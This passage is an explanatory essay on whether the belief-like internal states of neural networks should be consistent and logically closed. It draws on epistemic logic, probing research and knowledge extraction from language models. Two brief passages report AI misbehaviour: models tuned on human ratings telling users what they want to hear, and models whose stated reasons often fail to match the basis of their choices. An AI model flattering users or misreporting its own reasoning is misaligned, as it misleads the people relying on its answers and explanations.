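# Consistency and Logical Closure in the Internal Beliefs of Neural Networks

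## Propositions, neural networks and where a belief might be stored

Philosophers and logicians discuss two requirements for sets of beliefs, consistency and logical closure. A set is consistent if all its beliefs could be true together, and closed if it contains everything that follows from them. The same requirements come up for artificial neural networks, because researchers have begun to look inside large language models (the kind of network behind ChatGPT) for states that mark statements as true or false.

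If a network has such states, one can ask whether they ought to be consistent and closed. A separate question is whether anybody could check that they are, preferably before the network goes into use. A requirement that nobody can check is of little use to an engineer, though a philosopher may still care about it.

### Propositions and entailment

A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses, and it can be true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of "Snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss", two sentences that express the same proposition. Believing, hoping and doubting are attitudes to propositions, so one person may believe that Oslo is in Norway while another doubts it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* (2005) lists several things the term is used for, including the bearers of truth or falsity, the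 objects of belief and the meanings of sentences, and leaves open whether one kind of thing can be all of these. The difference between sentences and propositions matters in practice for a language model because the model receives sentences, and it may treat one as true without treating another with the same meaning as true.

Some propositions entail another when they cannot all be true while the other is false. Take these:

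- Oslo is in Norway.
- Norway is in Europe.
- Oslo is in Europe.

Anyone who accepts that Oslo is in Norway and that Norway is in Europe seems committed to Oslo's being in Europe. This inference depends on the meaning of "is in", since the same pattern fails with "borders". Portugal borders Spain and Spain borders France, but Portugal does not border France. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* distinguishes material consequence, which depends on the content of the claims, from formal consequence, which depends only on their structure. Its example of material consequence is the inference from "Peter is Greg's mother's brother's son" to "Peter is Greg's cousin".

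To make the Oslo step formal, one adds the rule that containment carries over. For any x, y and z:

in(x, y) and in(y, z) → in(x, z)

Substituting Oslo for x, Norway for y and Europe for z turns the rule into "if Oslo is in Norway and Norway is in Europe, then Oslo is in Europe". The two facts satisfy the condition, so the conclusion follows whatever the words mean.

If a system holds that Oslo is in Norway and that Norway is in Europe, but has no rule about containment, it breaks no formal law of logic when it fails to place Oslo in Europe, because it lacks a premise. What counts as a gap therefore depends on which rules the system accepts. Anyone who tests for missing consequences has to settle this, and the rules may be harder to find out than the facts the system holds.

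### Inside a language model

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) outlines how a language model uses its weights to process a prompt. A prompt such as "Oslo is in" reaches the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a long series of layers. Within each layer, the attention mechanism first moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the numbers for "in" come to reflect that the sentence is about Oslo. A small network then transforms each token's numbers separately. The model uses the final numbers at the last token to compute a probability for every token that could come next. A good model gives "Norway" a high probability and "aardvark"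 a low one.

The intermediate numbers that the layers produce, called activations, depend on the prompt, while the weights stay fixed after training.

Training software first gives the model the opening of a passage of ordinary text, compares its prediction with the token that actually comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable in future. It repeats this over a large part of the internet. Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights further, often to favour answers that people have rated highly. Nobody needs to enter the proposition that Oslo is in Norway as a separate item during this process. If the trained network holds that proposition, a likely reason is that doing so improved its predictions.

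To find out whether activations carry some property, researchers train a probe, a small classifier whose only input is activations. To look for truth, they collect many statements whose truth value they know, run each through the model and record the activations at a chosen layer. They fit the probe to distinguish the activations for true statements from those for false ones, then test it on statements they held back. Herrmann and Levinstein compare probing to working out from a brain scan alone whether a person believes a claim.

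They also offer a toy picture. Suppose the activations for a statement consisted of just two numbers, so that each statement was a dot on a sheet of paper. If the dots for true statements lie mostly towards one edge and those for false statements towards the other, an arrow from the false to the true marks a truth direction. The simplest probe measures how far along the arrow a new dot lies. It computes

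score = w · h + b

where h is the list of activations, w the direction and b a constant that sets the dividing line, and it counts a positive score as "true". Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and a model might separate truth from falsehood in some way that no single arrow captures.

A probe that works well has found only a correlation, which is weak evidence on its own. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, discusses an experiment that provides better evidence. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network to play the board game Othello and found that probes could read off the state of the board, for example that there was a black tile on the square e4. They then altered the activations so that the probe would read a white tile there, and the network's moves changed to ones more appropriate to a white tile. This shows that the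 internal state affects what the network does. An internal state that marks a proposition as true or likely and helps determine the network's behaviour is a belief representation. People dispute whether it deserves the word "belief", but we can ask about consistency and closure either way.

### Stored beliefs and current judgements

People believe many things that they are not thinking about. Chalmers believes that Paris is the capital of France even when he is asleep, and he contrasts this with actively judging that France has won more medals than Australia. Philosophers call the sleeper's belief dispositional and the active judgement occurrent. Chalmers applies the distinction to neural networks, where he says the weights encode dispositional attitudes and the activations encode occurrent ones. A network has activations only while it processes an input, so any beliefs it has at other times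 must be in its weights.

A judgement need not come from a stored belief. If a model reads that Greg lives in Italy, its activations may represent this even though its weights contain nothing about this Greg. Feng and colleagues (2024), whose method Chalmers describes, built probes that decode such propositions from a model's activations as it reads a short invented scene. Conversely, a model processing a cake recipe presumably still stores information about Norway, but a probe might not detect it in its activations.

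A probe reads a model's current judgement on one input, so researchers have to infer a stored belief from many such readings. That inference looks safe enough when the model gives the same answer however the question is worded. But Chalmers notes that on many issues the verdict depends on the prompt, and suggests that the model then makes different judgements at different times and has no stable belief. He compares these cases to what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing" in people. If he is right, some apparent contradictions are not conflicts between stored beliefs, because the model has no stored belief on that point.

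Researchers have also tried to find out which part of a network a stored fact depends on. In the best-known attempt, Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) gave the language model GPT-J a prompt about where the Eiffel Tower is, corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the answer "Paris" disappeared, and then restored the original activations piece by piece to see which ones brought it back. Apart from activations just before the output, which would be expected to matter, certain activations in a middle layer had the largest effect. When researchers adjusted the weights at that layer, the model placed the tower in Rome. This gives some reason to think that stored facts have approximate locations in the network. But Chalmers points out that the method tests one fact at a time, and the researcher has to choose that fact beforehand, so it does not find beliefs that nobody suspected.

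### Explicit and derivable beliefs

Most people would say they believe there are fewer than nine planets, fewer than ten, fewer than eleven, and so on indefinitely. It seems unlikely that they store a separate record for each belief. On the usual account, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief, a person explicitly believes that there are eight planets because a representation with that content is in memory, and implicitly believes the rest because they can quickly derive it from that representation. Since quickness is a matter of degree, there is no sharp line between an implicit belief and a consequence the person has never drawn, though there may be one between what a mind has stored and what it has not.

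Chalmers meets the same difficulty with AI systems. A system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. If so, it has infinitely many beliefs, which cannot all be listed. He considers restricting the list to active judgements, or to the attitudes that matter most. In artificial intelligence, the distinction between implicit and explicit belief goes back at least to *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (Levesque, 1984). Levesque wanted an account of belief for knowledge bases that was computationally more workable than the standard logical models of the time.

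For a network, the distinction concerns how it produces an answer. One network might link "Oslo" directly to "Europe". Another might link "Oslo" to "Norway" and "Norway" to "Europe", and combine the two links when someone asks. Both give the right answer, but if an engineer changes the stored information about Norway, only the second network's answer about Oslo should change. The second network also needs more steps, and may fail on a question that leaves no room for them. A real model could well contain both routes, because its training text probably includes sentences that directly state that Oslo is in Europe.

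A mind may not need separate steps to work out what follows from its beliefs. A map that draws Oslo inside Norway and Norway inside Europe already shows Oslo inside Europe, so nobody has to infer it. Some philosophers think that human beliefs have this map-like form. The encyclopedia's entry on belief notes that this would explain why changing one belief seems to change many others at once, but that it makes inconsistent beliefs hard to account for unless a mind contains several maps. If a mind stores sentences instead, its inconsistencies are easy to explain, but it must infer each consequence. Neural networks need not store beliefs in either form.

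A system can also follow a policy that it doesn't store as a proposition. The entry describes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a chess program that almost always tries to get its queen out early. No line of the program contains that policy or allows it to be quickly derived, because it emerges from many features together. If a network can behave as though p were true in this way, a search for stored representations of p would miss it.

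### Databases and trained networks

Early work on artificial intelligence avoided these difficulties by writing the beliefs down. McCarthy (1958), in *Programs with Common Sense*, proposed a program, the "advice taker", that would reason from a list of sentences in a formal language. To plan a trip to the airport, it would start from premises such as at(I, desk) and at(desk, home), along with a rule that "at" is transitive, as in the Oslo example. The rule is doubtful here, because if "at" means "right beside", a long enough chain of neighbouring objects would make distant things count as right beside each other. McCarthy held that a program has common sense if it automatically deduces a wide enough class of immediate consequences from what it knows. He also warned that it should never apply its deduction routine to everything it knows at once, because that would take too long.

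A program can check an explicit list of propositions for gaps and contradictions before a user receives a wrong answer. Suppose a database of places has one row for "Oslo, in, Norway" and another for "Norway, in, Europe". A program can apply the rule that containment is transitive to every pair of linked rows and report that "Oslo, in, Europe" is missing. Given a further rule that no city lies in two continents, it can also report a contradiction if some row puts Oslo in Asia.

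A trained network has no such rows. Its owner can read every weight, but the weights are unlabeled numbers, and nothing in the file marks which ones bear on Oslo. The nearest thing to a list comes from prompting the model. *GPTKB*, a series of projects by Simon Razniewski's group in Dresden, starts from a single subject and prompts a model for facts about it in the form subject, predicate, object. Each named thing among the objects becomes a new subject, and the process repeats. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) describes a run on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini that began with the engineer Vannevar Bush and yielded 101 million statements in 27 hours, for $3,500, before it reached a preset limit. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *GPTKB v1.5*, spent $14,000 to extract 100 million from GPT-4.1. The version in *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) has only 38.4 million statements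 about 1.6 million things, but it identifies which names refer to the same thing and is stored in an ordinary database that anyone can query.

One could check such a database for contradictions and gaps, but it records the model's answers rather than reading out its weights. Giordano, Hu and Razniewski (2026), whose tool *GPTKB Studio* lets users build such databases themselves, call the result a lower bound on what a model holds, because the wording of the prompt can affect the output. The language of the prompt matters too. Google's Gemma 4 26B produced 63,900 facts about San Francisco when they asked in Spanish and 51,200 in English. These databases also consist of facts about particular things, so a general rule like the one about containment may never appear in them, even if the model constantly relies on it.

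Software that merges different mentions of the same entity can also introduce errors. When Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski checked samples by hand, 98% of the mergers between mentions with the same name were correct, as were 91% of those between mentions with different names. These rates are good, but they could still produce many errors over millions of statements. If a list placed Oslo in both Norway and Minnesota, the model might hold contradictory beliefs, or the software might have merged the Norwegian capital with the small town of Oslo, Minnesota.

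## What consistency and closure require

A believer's beliefs are consistent if they could all be true together, and closed if the believer also believes everything they entail, individually or jointly.

The Oslo beliefs show that a set can be consistent without being closed. Suppose someone believes only that Oslo is in Norway and that Norway is in Europe. If we treat the rule about containment as part of what "in" means, these beliefs entail that Oslo is in Europe. The set is consistent because both beliefs are true, but it is not closed because "Oslo is in Europe" is missing. If the person then comes to believe that Oslo is not in Europe, the set becomes inconsistent, but checking the beliefs in pairs would not reveal this because any two of the three could be true together.

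A closed set can also be inconsistent. The set of all propositions is closed because nothing is missing from it, and inconsistent because it contains the negation of every proposition in it. In classical logic, it is the only set that is both closed and inconsistent.

### Why a contradiction spreads

To see why, take a closed set that contains some proposition p and also its denial, not-p. Let q be any proposition at all.

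1. The set contains p.
2. Since p entails "p or q", the set contains "p or q".
3. The set contains not-p.
4. Since "p or q" and not-p together entail q, the set contains q.

If a logically closed set contains both "Oslo is in Europe" and its denial, it contains every other proposition too, including both "Lima is in Japan" and "Lima is not in Japan". Logicians call this explosion. The three Oslo beliefs do not include a proposition and its denial, but their closure does, because the two facts about Norway imply "Oslo is in Europe" and the set already contains its denial.

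The same result follows more quickly from the definition of entailment. Inconsistent premises cannot all be true, so they cannot all be true while q is false. They therefore entail every statement q.

Most people probably have at least one contradiction among their beliefs. In classical logic a contradiction entails every claim, including that Lima is in Japan, which they don't believe. Their beliefs are therefore not fully closed, so philosophers and logicians have looked for weaker versions of the requirement.

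### Versions of closure

The simplest restriction is single-premise closure, which covers only the consequences of a single belief. Even this is too much to expect of ordinary people. Someone who thinks it is 8:30 in the evening presumably also thinks it is not yet nine o'clock, but other consequences are harder to work out. *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions* (Hoek, 2024) gives the example of Joe, who believes that a box holds exactly thirteen cartons of a dozen eggs each. Joe need not believe that it holds 156 eggs, because he may not have done the multiplication.

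Closure under several premises requires more, because the believer must also combine separate beliefs. Going from a belief that p and a separate belief that q to the single belief "p and q" is called adjunction. The Oslo inference needs this step because neither fact about Norway is enough alone. Explosion needs it too, so a person whose beliefs are closed only under single premises can believe p and also believe not-p without believing everything, as long as they never combine the two into one belief. Some philosophers describe the mind as a set of compartments for this reason. Adjunction also looks doubtful when beliefs are less than certain, which is the source of the preface paradox.

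A different approach holds believers only to implications that they themselves accept. If an agent believes p and believes "if p then q", it must believe q:

B(p) and B(p → q) ⇒ B(q)

Here B(p) means that the agent believes p. This requirement seems fairer to a system that lacks the rule about containment, but it is modest only if the agent believes few implications. Suppose the agent believes every truth of logic. Whenever p₁ and p₂ entail q, the agent then believes "if p₁, then if p₂, then q". If it also believes p₁ and p₂, applying the rule twice yields belief in q. The same argument extends to more premises, so the agent's beliefs must again be closed under entailment from any number of premises.

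One could instead require only the obvious steps. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), Christopher Cherniak argued that a minimally rational person generally sees the direct consequences of their beliefs and avoids blatant inconsistencies, but may miss the rest. But a closed set must also contain the obvious consequences of the obvious consequences, and so on, and a long mathematical proof may consist entirely of steps that anyone can follow. Limiting the number of steps would stop this, but any particular limit seems arbitrary.

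Hoek responds by allowing only steps that take no effort, since even a long series of them takes none. If Jill believes that tigers and zebras are striped, she already believes that tigers are striped. Repeatedly dropping parts of a conjunction never leads to an unexpected conclusion, because a part of a part is also a part of the original belief.

Finally, closure can be relative to a finite list of questions. The believer must then accept every answer to these questions that follows from what it already accepts. Any actual test of a language model has to take roughly this form, because nobody can ask it infinitely many questions. Even a short list can still take a lot of computation to check, because the shortest proof that an answer follows may pass through many propositions that are not on the list.

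Consistency also has weaker versions. One requires only that a believer never accept a self-contradictory proposition, such as "Oslo is and is not in Europe". A stronger one also forbids believing both a proposition and its denial. The three Oslo beliefs meet both requirements and fail only full consistency, which requires that all beliefs could be true together. Hoek points out that adjunction removes the difference between these versions, because someone who conjoins the three beliefs gets a single belief that contradicts itself.

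All these requirements concern belief. Fred Dretske and Robert Nozick's well-known case against closure is about knowledge instead, and a person may believe a consequence of what they know without knowing it.

### Hintikka's model of belief

The standard formal model of belief fully satisfies the closure requirement, even when its users don't want it to. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka introduced the model in his book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). It is based on possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could be.

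The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the example of Zoe, who cannot see her yard but has excellent hearing. The yard may or may not contain a hen, and may or may not contain a dog, so there are four possible worlds. The hen clucks all the time and the dog never barks. When Zoe hears clucking, she can rule out the two worlds without a hen, but she can't tell whether she is in the world with a hen and a dog or the world with only a hen.

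The encyclopedia uses the example to explain knowledge. For belief, the relevant worlds are those compatible with what Zoe believes, and she believes whatever is true in all of them. If these are the two worlds with a hen, she believes that there is a hen. She has no belief either way about the dog, since it is present in only one of them. She also believes that there is a hen or a dog, because that is true in both worlds, even if she has never considered it.

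Closure follows in a few lines. Treat a proposition as the set of worlds in which it is true, and let W be the set of worlds compatible with what the agent believes. The agent believes p exactly when every world in W is a world where p is true:

W ⊆ p

Now suppose that p entails q. Then there is no world where p is true and q false, so every p-world is a q-world:

p ⊆ q

Since W lies inside p and p lies inside q, W lies inside q. So the agent believes q.

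The same holds for more than one premise. If W lies inside both p₁ and p₂, it lies inside their overlap. If p₁ and p₂ together entail q, the overlap lies inside q, so W does too. A truth of logic holds in every world, so W lies inside it whatever the agent believes. The agent therefore believes every truth of logic and every consequence of its beliefs. Philosophers call this logical omniscience.

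In Hintikka's framework, closure follows from the definition of belief, but consistency is an optional condition. If no world is compatible with everything the agent believes, W is empty. The empty set is a subset of every set, so the agent believes every proposition, which is the same result as explosion. Halpern and Pucella (2007), in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, distinguish versions of the model that allow this from versions that require at least one world in W.

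Hintikka's model is attractive because it accounts for beliefs about things a person has never considered, without needing a separate record of each one. In *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief*, Jens Kipper, Alexander Kocurek and Zeynep Soysal describe a driver who swerves to avoid a moose. It seems fair to say that the driver believes the moose is larger than a golf ball, even without having thought about golf balls. But the model also implies that the driver believes every theorem of mathematics. As Hoek observes, an ideally rational person could solve a Rubik's cube just by seeing how it was scrambled, and would have no reason to buy a calculator.

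One also cannot keep the model and require closure only under obvious steps. If p entails q, then p and "p and q" are true in exactly the same worlds, so the model treats them as one proposition. Joe's belief that there are thirteen cartons is then the same as the belief that there are thirteen cartons and 156 eggs, and he only has to drop the first half of that conjunction to believe that there are 156 eggs. Hoek concludes that, on this view of belief, there is no closure requirement between the most trivial one and the complete one.

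### Implicit belief, awareness and impossible worlds

Hintikka mentioned that his model could be read as describing what follows from an agent's knowledge, though he did not favour that reading. Levesque adopted it in his account of knowledge bases. He held that logical omniscience is harmless for implicit belief, which covers whatever follows from what the agent explicitly believes, but that explicit belief needs its own logic.

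Levesque modeled explicit belief using situations instead of worlds. Situations may be incomplete or incoherent, so a proposition can be true in a situation, false in it, neither, or both. An agent explicitly believes a proposition when it is true in every situation the agent allows. If one of those situations leaves out Oslo, the agent need not believe that Oslo either is or is not in Norway. If p is both true and false in a situation, q need not be true there, so an agent with contradictory beliefs no longer has to believe everything. Explicit belief therefore does not follow classical logic.

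The agent still has to believe everything that follows by the weaker logic, including some long rearrangements of "and" and "or". A simple failure to combine two beliefs is harder to describe. Suppose someone believes that Oslo is in Norway and that either Oslo is not in Norway or it is in Europe, but has not connected the two. Both beliefs are true in every situation this person allows. If one of those situations does not place Oslo in Europe, the either-or belief can be true there only if "Oslo is in Norway" is false as well as true. This seems the wrong explanation for someone who is not confused about where Oslo is and has simply not thought about it.

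In *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1985), Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern extended Levesque's logic and also proposed a different approach, in which a person must be aware of a concept before having beliefs about it. They kept Hintikka's worlds and added a list of the sentences that the agent is aware of. The agent explicitly believes a sentence if it is true in every world in W and is also on the list. For example, King William III believed that England could avoid war with France, which entails that it could avoid nuclear war with France. In this model, he did not explicitly believe that England could avoid nuclear war, because his list had no sentences about nuclear weapons.

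The person building the model chooses what goes on the list. With no further rules, someone can believe that tigers and zebras are striped without believing that tigers are. The person building the model can add rules, such as that anyone aware of a sentence is also aware of its parts. This rule restores closure under believed implication. Anyone who believes "if p then q" is then aware of q, and if they also believe p, q is true throughout W, so they must believe q.

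The word "awareness" is also ambiguous. It can mean having the concepts, having the matter in mind, or having worked out the answer. If someone asks Joe whether his box holds 156 eggs, he understands the question and has it in mind, so he is aware of the proposition in the first two senses, and the model implies that he now believes it. The model avoids this result only if Joe doesn't count as aware of the proposition until he has done the sum. That may be a workable definition, but it does little to explain why he lacked the belief.

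Contradictory beliefs are a worse problem. In another of Hoek's examples, a man knows that he must go to Sarah's birthday party and that it is on Wednesday, but he looks in his diary and comes to believe that his Wednesday evening is free. No possible world makes all three beliefs true, so W is empty and every sentence is true throughout it. His explicit beliefs are then all the sentences on his awareness list, so if he is aware of the suggestion that the party is on Thursday, he believes that too.

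Logicians can describe the man with the diary better if they include impossible worlds, where the laws of logic may fail. Halpern and Pucella trace this approach to Veikko Rantala (1982). In their version, an impossible world is a list of sentences, and a sentence is true there if it is on the list. One such world may contain all three of the man's beliefs and no sentence about Thursday. In another, there may be thirteen full cartons but only 150 eggs, and if Joe has not ruled that world out, he does not believe that there are 156. Halpern and Pucella show that if an agent allows even one possible world, the agent's beliefs are consistent, because all of them are true in that world. The man's beliefs are inconsistent, so every world he allows must be impossible.

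Impossible worlds make it easy to describe any failure of logic, and this is also the main objection to them. According to a theorem that Halpern and Pucella review, for any finite set of sentences there is a model in which an agent believes exactly those sentences. It is therefore as easy to model Jill, who believes that tigers and zebras are striped but not that tigers are, as Joe, who fails to multiply. Excluding the worlds with obvious faults would require saying which faults are obvious, which is the same problem that obvious steps raised. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, makes a related objection to the logician Max Cresswell's approach. He argues that once the approach is amended to avoid its worst consequences, it reduces to a model in which the agent simply has a stock of sentences, which supporters of possible worlds had wanted to avoid.

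### Beliefs as answers to questions

Hoek tries to find the middle ground by changing what a belief is about. On his account, a person believes a proposition only as an answer to some question, and a question is a way of dividing up the possible worlds. "What month is it?" divides them into twelve groups. "What is the date?" divides each of those groups further, by date. The month question is part of the date question because any complete answer about the date also settles the month.

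Hoek requires a person's beliefs to fit together only where the questions they answer overlap. Someone who believes, in answer to the question of what the date is, that it is 13 March must also believe that it is March. Beliefs about the parts of a question also constrain beliefs about the whole. If you are sure that Beth's house number is 22 but cannot decide between 22 Broad Street and 22 High Street, you cannot also be sure which street she lives on. Where two questions share a part, the answers must agree on it. No minimally rational person believes both that Jill and Jack are over twenty-one and that Jane and Jill are under eighteen, because the beliefs conflict on Jill's age.

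Hoek calls such a conflict a blatant inconsistency. Other inconsistencies are opaque, and a minimally rational person may have them. Such a person might believe that Hob is taller than Nob, Nob is taller than Cob, and Cob is taller than Hob. Each belief answers a question about two of the men, and any two of these questions overlap on one man's height. The beliefs do not disagree about any one man's height, and the conflict appears only when somebody asks how tall all three are. Hoek compares this to an M. C. Escher drawing in which every small region makes sense but the whole does not.

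Much the same explanation applies to the Oslo beliefs. "Which country is Oslo in?" and "Which continent is Norway in?" are separate questions, and neither has "Which continent is Oslo in?" as a part. So a person may answer the first two correctly and have no view on the third, or even a false one. Once they consider, as a single question, which country Oslo is in and which continent each country is in, they have to use both beliefs to answer it, and the combined answer implies that Oslo is in Europe. If they had believed otherwise, their beliefs are now blatantly inconsistent and they must give up at least one of them.

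On this picture, deduction consists largely of asking new questions, and some evidence suggests that people reason this way. Hoek cites a puzzle that the psychologists Maggie Toplak and Keith Stanovich gave to students. Jack is looking at Kate, and Kate is looking at George. Jack is unmarried and George is married. Is an unmarried person looking at a married one? The answer is yes, because if Kate is married, Jack is the unmarried person looking at a married one, and if she is unmarried, Kate is. But 86% of the students answered that there was not enough information. The inference becomes easy when someone asks whether Kate is married, even if nobody answers. Hintikka's model cannot represent the benefit of this hint, because "Kate is married or she is not" is true in every world and so rules none out.

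Hoek had set out the main principles earlier, in *Questions in Action* (2022). In *Idle Questions*, Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal (2024) reply with the case of Chip, who has memorised his debit card's three-digit security code, 107. Any complete answer to "What is the code?" settles whether the code is prime, because each number is prime or not in every possible world. This makes the question about primality part of the question about the code, so Hoek's rule implies that Chip believes that his code is prime and that it is the 28th prime number. But Chip may know the code, and know what a prime is, without ever having checked whether 107 is prime.

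This objection is serious because the case is so ordinary. Hoek's rule avoids this result if Chip's belief answers only the narrower question "Is the code 107?", because "no" would leave open whether the code is prime. But Chip can surely answer the wider question when a bank clerk asks it. The problem arises because Hoek still defines questions in terms of possible worlds. Arithmetic is the same in all of them, so some of the omniscience Hoek wanted to remove comes back wherever a question has numbers for answers. Teague argues that a similar problem affects attitudes directed at questions, such as wondering, and that Hoek's kind of solution is much less convincing there.

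A question that distinguishes fewer possibilities is not always easier to answer. Kipper and colleagues estimate that it takes about 133 bits of information to specify a position in chess, and only one bit to say whether a player can force checkmate. Yet anyone who knows the game can take in the position at a glance, while even a grandmaster may be unable to tell whether checkmate can be forced. The difficulty comes from the time the calculation takes, which the number of possibilities does not measure.

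In *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief*, Kipper and colleagues suggest that to believe something is, roughly, to be disposed to answer questions using a procedure that gets the agent to act on it, in good time and in normal circumstances. This account doesn't require beliefs to be closed under logical consequence in general, but agents hold many beliefs together because one procedure supports them all. Most people check whether 294 is divisible by 6 partly by checking whether it is even, so if they conclude that it is divisible by 6, they will also believe that it is divisible by 2. Someone who has memorised the multiples of 6 might believe the first without believing the second.

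## Arguments for and against demanding them of a network

Nobody's beliefs are fully closed, and probably nobody's are fully consistent, so anyone who holds a neural network to either standard should have a reason. Philosophers have offered several reasons for holding people to these standards. Some also apply to networks, but they usually support only a weaker requirement, and they support consistency better than closure.

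### What makes a state a belief

In two essays, *Paradoxes of Irrationality* (1982) and *Incoherence and Irrationality* (1985), the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that a state must stand in logical relations to other states to be a belief at all. Suppose someone seems to believe that it is about to rain, and also that whenever it rains it pours, but does not believe that it is about to pour. Davidson thinks we would then have trouble maintaining that the first state really was a belief about rain. The argument runs:

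1. A state counts as the belief that p partly because of its logical relations to the believer's other attitudes.
2. States that generally lacked these relations would therefore not be beliefs.
3. So anything that has beliefs has beliefs that mostly respect logic.

Lewis (1974) reached a similar view in *Radical Interpretation* by imagining someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes and wants. Lewis held that something counts as Karl's system of beliefs and desires only if it more or less fits the common-sense principles that connect these attitudes with each other, with evidence and with behaviour.

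An obvious objection is that people contradict themselves and still have beliefs. Davidson himself once walked into his neighbour's house thinking it was his own. He accepted a drink from the neighbour's wife and noticed that much of the furniture was new, then slowly realised that the room was a mirror image of his own. Until then he had explained away each oddity, against his own standards for weighing evidence. Davidson answers that we can make sense of such lapses against a background of mostly coherent belief, and that nobody can say in advance how large a lapse may be. This answer saves the second premise but leaves only a modest conclusion, because a network could contradict itself about Oslo and a thousand other places and still have beliefs.

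The conclusion also gives an engineer little to act on. If a network's states did not follow logic at all, the argument would show that the network had no beliefs, but lacking beliefs is not necessarily an engineering flaw, since a good bridge has none either.

Another version allows for mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* describes a comparison between logic and the rules of chess. Someone who makes an illegal move is still playing chess if they would take it back when someone pointed it out. Similarly, a thinker may make logical errors but must be able to recognise them. One could therefore test a model by showing it its own contradictions and seeing how it responds. The result would be hard to interpret, though. Herrmann and Levinstein remark that fine-tuning on human ratings tends to make models better at telling users what they want to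 hear, so a model might withdraw a correct answer as readily as a wrong one.

Herrmann and Levinstein draw on this tradition for four standards that a state inside a language model should meet before anyone calls it a belief. Accuracy requires the verdicts that a probe reads from the state to be mostly true on questions the model should be able to answer correctly. Coherence requires these verdicts to be consistent, or nearly so, and to stay the same when someone rewords a sentence without changing its meaning. It also requires the method to work on logical combinations. For example, a probe that can read the model's verdicts on "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" should also be able to read its verdict on the two joined by "and". Uniformity requires the same method to work across subjects, such as cities and numbers. Use requires the model to rely on the state in producing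 its output.

All four come in degrees, and coherence is not enough by itself. A probe could mark exactly the sentences that are true in a possible world where Napoleon won at Waterloo. Those sentences would be consistent and closed, since whatever follows from truths in a world is also true there, but many of them would be false. Requiring accuracy rules out this probe, but researchers can only test accuracy on settled facts, where truth usually coincides with other properties, such as being both true and easy to verify online. Coherence can be tested without settled facts. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a model should not accept both that it does and that it doesn't.

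### Truth

A plainer argument for consistency starts from the premise that beliefs ought to be true. The members of an inconsistent set cannot all be true, so anyone who believes them all has at least one false belief, whatever the world is like. Among n beliefs that contradict one another, the share of falsehoods is at least

1/n

The minimum error rate is a half for a proposition and its denial, and a third for the three Oslo beliefs. If a contradiction emerges only from a thousand beliefs taken together, the minimum is 0.1%, which would be excellent for an encyclopedia. A contradiction among a few beliefs is therefore much stronger evidence that something is wrong than a contradiction that requires many.

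One objection is that consistency does not make beliefs truer. Someone with the three Oslo beliefs can become consistent by giving up the false one, that Oslo is not in Europe, or a true one, that Oslo is in Norway. A conspiracy theory can be consistent and almost entirely false. This objection is correct, but it does not refute the argument, which is only that a contradiction guarantees an error. That guarantee helps someone inspecting a network, who can find a contradiction without knowing the right answer. Consistency is less useful as a training target, because a network that learned only to avoid contradictions might discard its true beliefs.

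The same argument supports closure less strongly. The consequences of a true belief are also true, so adding them introduces no errors, but the consequences of a false belief may be false. A network that wrongly places Oslo in Sweden and draws the consequences will also conclude that people in Oslo pay in Swedish kronor and vote for the Swedish parliament, so it will make three mistakes instead of one. However, each false consequence could contradict something the network has right, such as the currency that people in Oslo actually use, and the contradiction would expose the original mistake.

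### Explaining and predicting behaviour

People attribute beliefs largely to explain and predict what someone will do, and beliefs do this only in combination. In an example Davidson takes from Freud, a man walking in a park stumbles on a branch, thinks it dangerous, and throws it into a hedge. On the tram home it occurs to him that the branch may be sticking out of the hedge, so he gets off, goes back and returns it to the path. To explain why he left the tram, we need his desire that nobody get hurt, his belief that the branch is dangerous where it is, and his belief that he can move it by going back.

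These attitudes also have to fit together. If the man also believed that the branch was harmless in the hedge, his beliefs would explain both staying on the tram and leaving it, and we could predict neither. Lewis holds that we can treat Karl as a rational agent only if his beliefs and desires are coherent enough for us to compare how good each possible action would be from his point of view. The argument also supports a little closure, because the man has to combine his beliefs and conclude that getting off the tram would help.

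Herrmann and Levinstein imagine how this might look in a language model. A user who wants to save money asks which of two similar record players to buy, one for $50 and one for $75. Researchers find the activations for "75 is bigger than 50" and shift them towards representing that claim as false. If the model now recommends the $75 player because it is cheaper, that is evidence that it was using that representation as a belief, together with the prices and the user's goal.

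But prediction may not require anything as elaborate as a coherent set of beliefs. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked language models, among them OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, to choose between pairs of options. In one version these were two drugs that each rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. From a model's choices on 400 problems they fitted a formula for the probability P that it would choose option A over option B:

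log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

Each d is the difference between A and B on one attribute, and each β is the weight the model appears to give that attribute. On 100 new problems, the formula correctly predicted 80.4% of choices, averaged over all the models and subjects, while guessing would get about half right. The attribute the models named as most important matched the one that most favoured the predicted choice in only 61% of cases.

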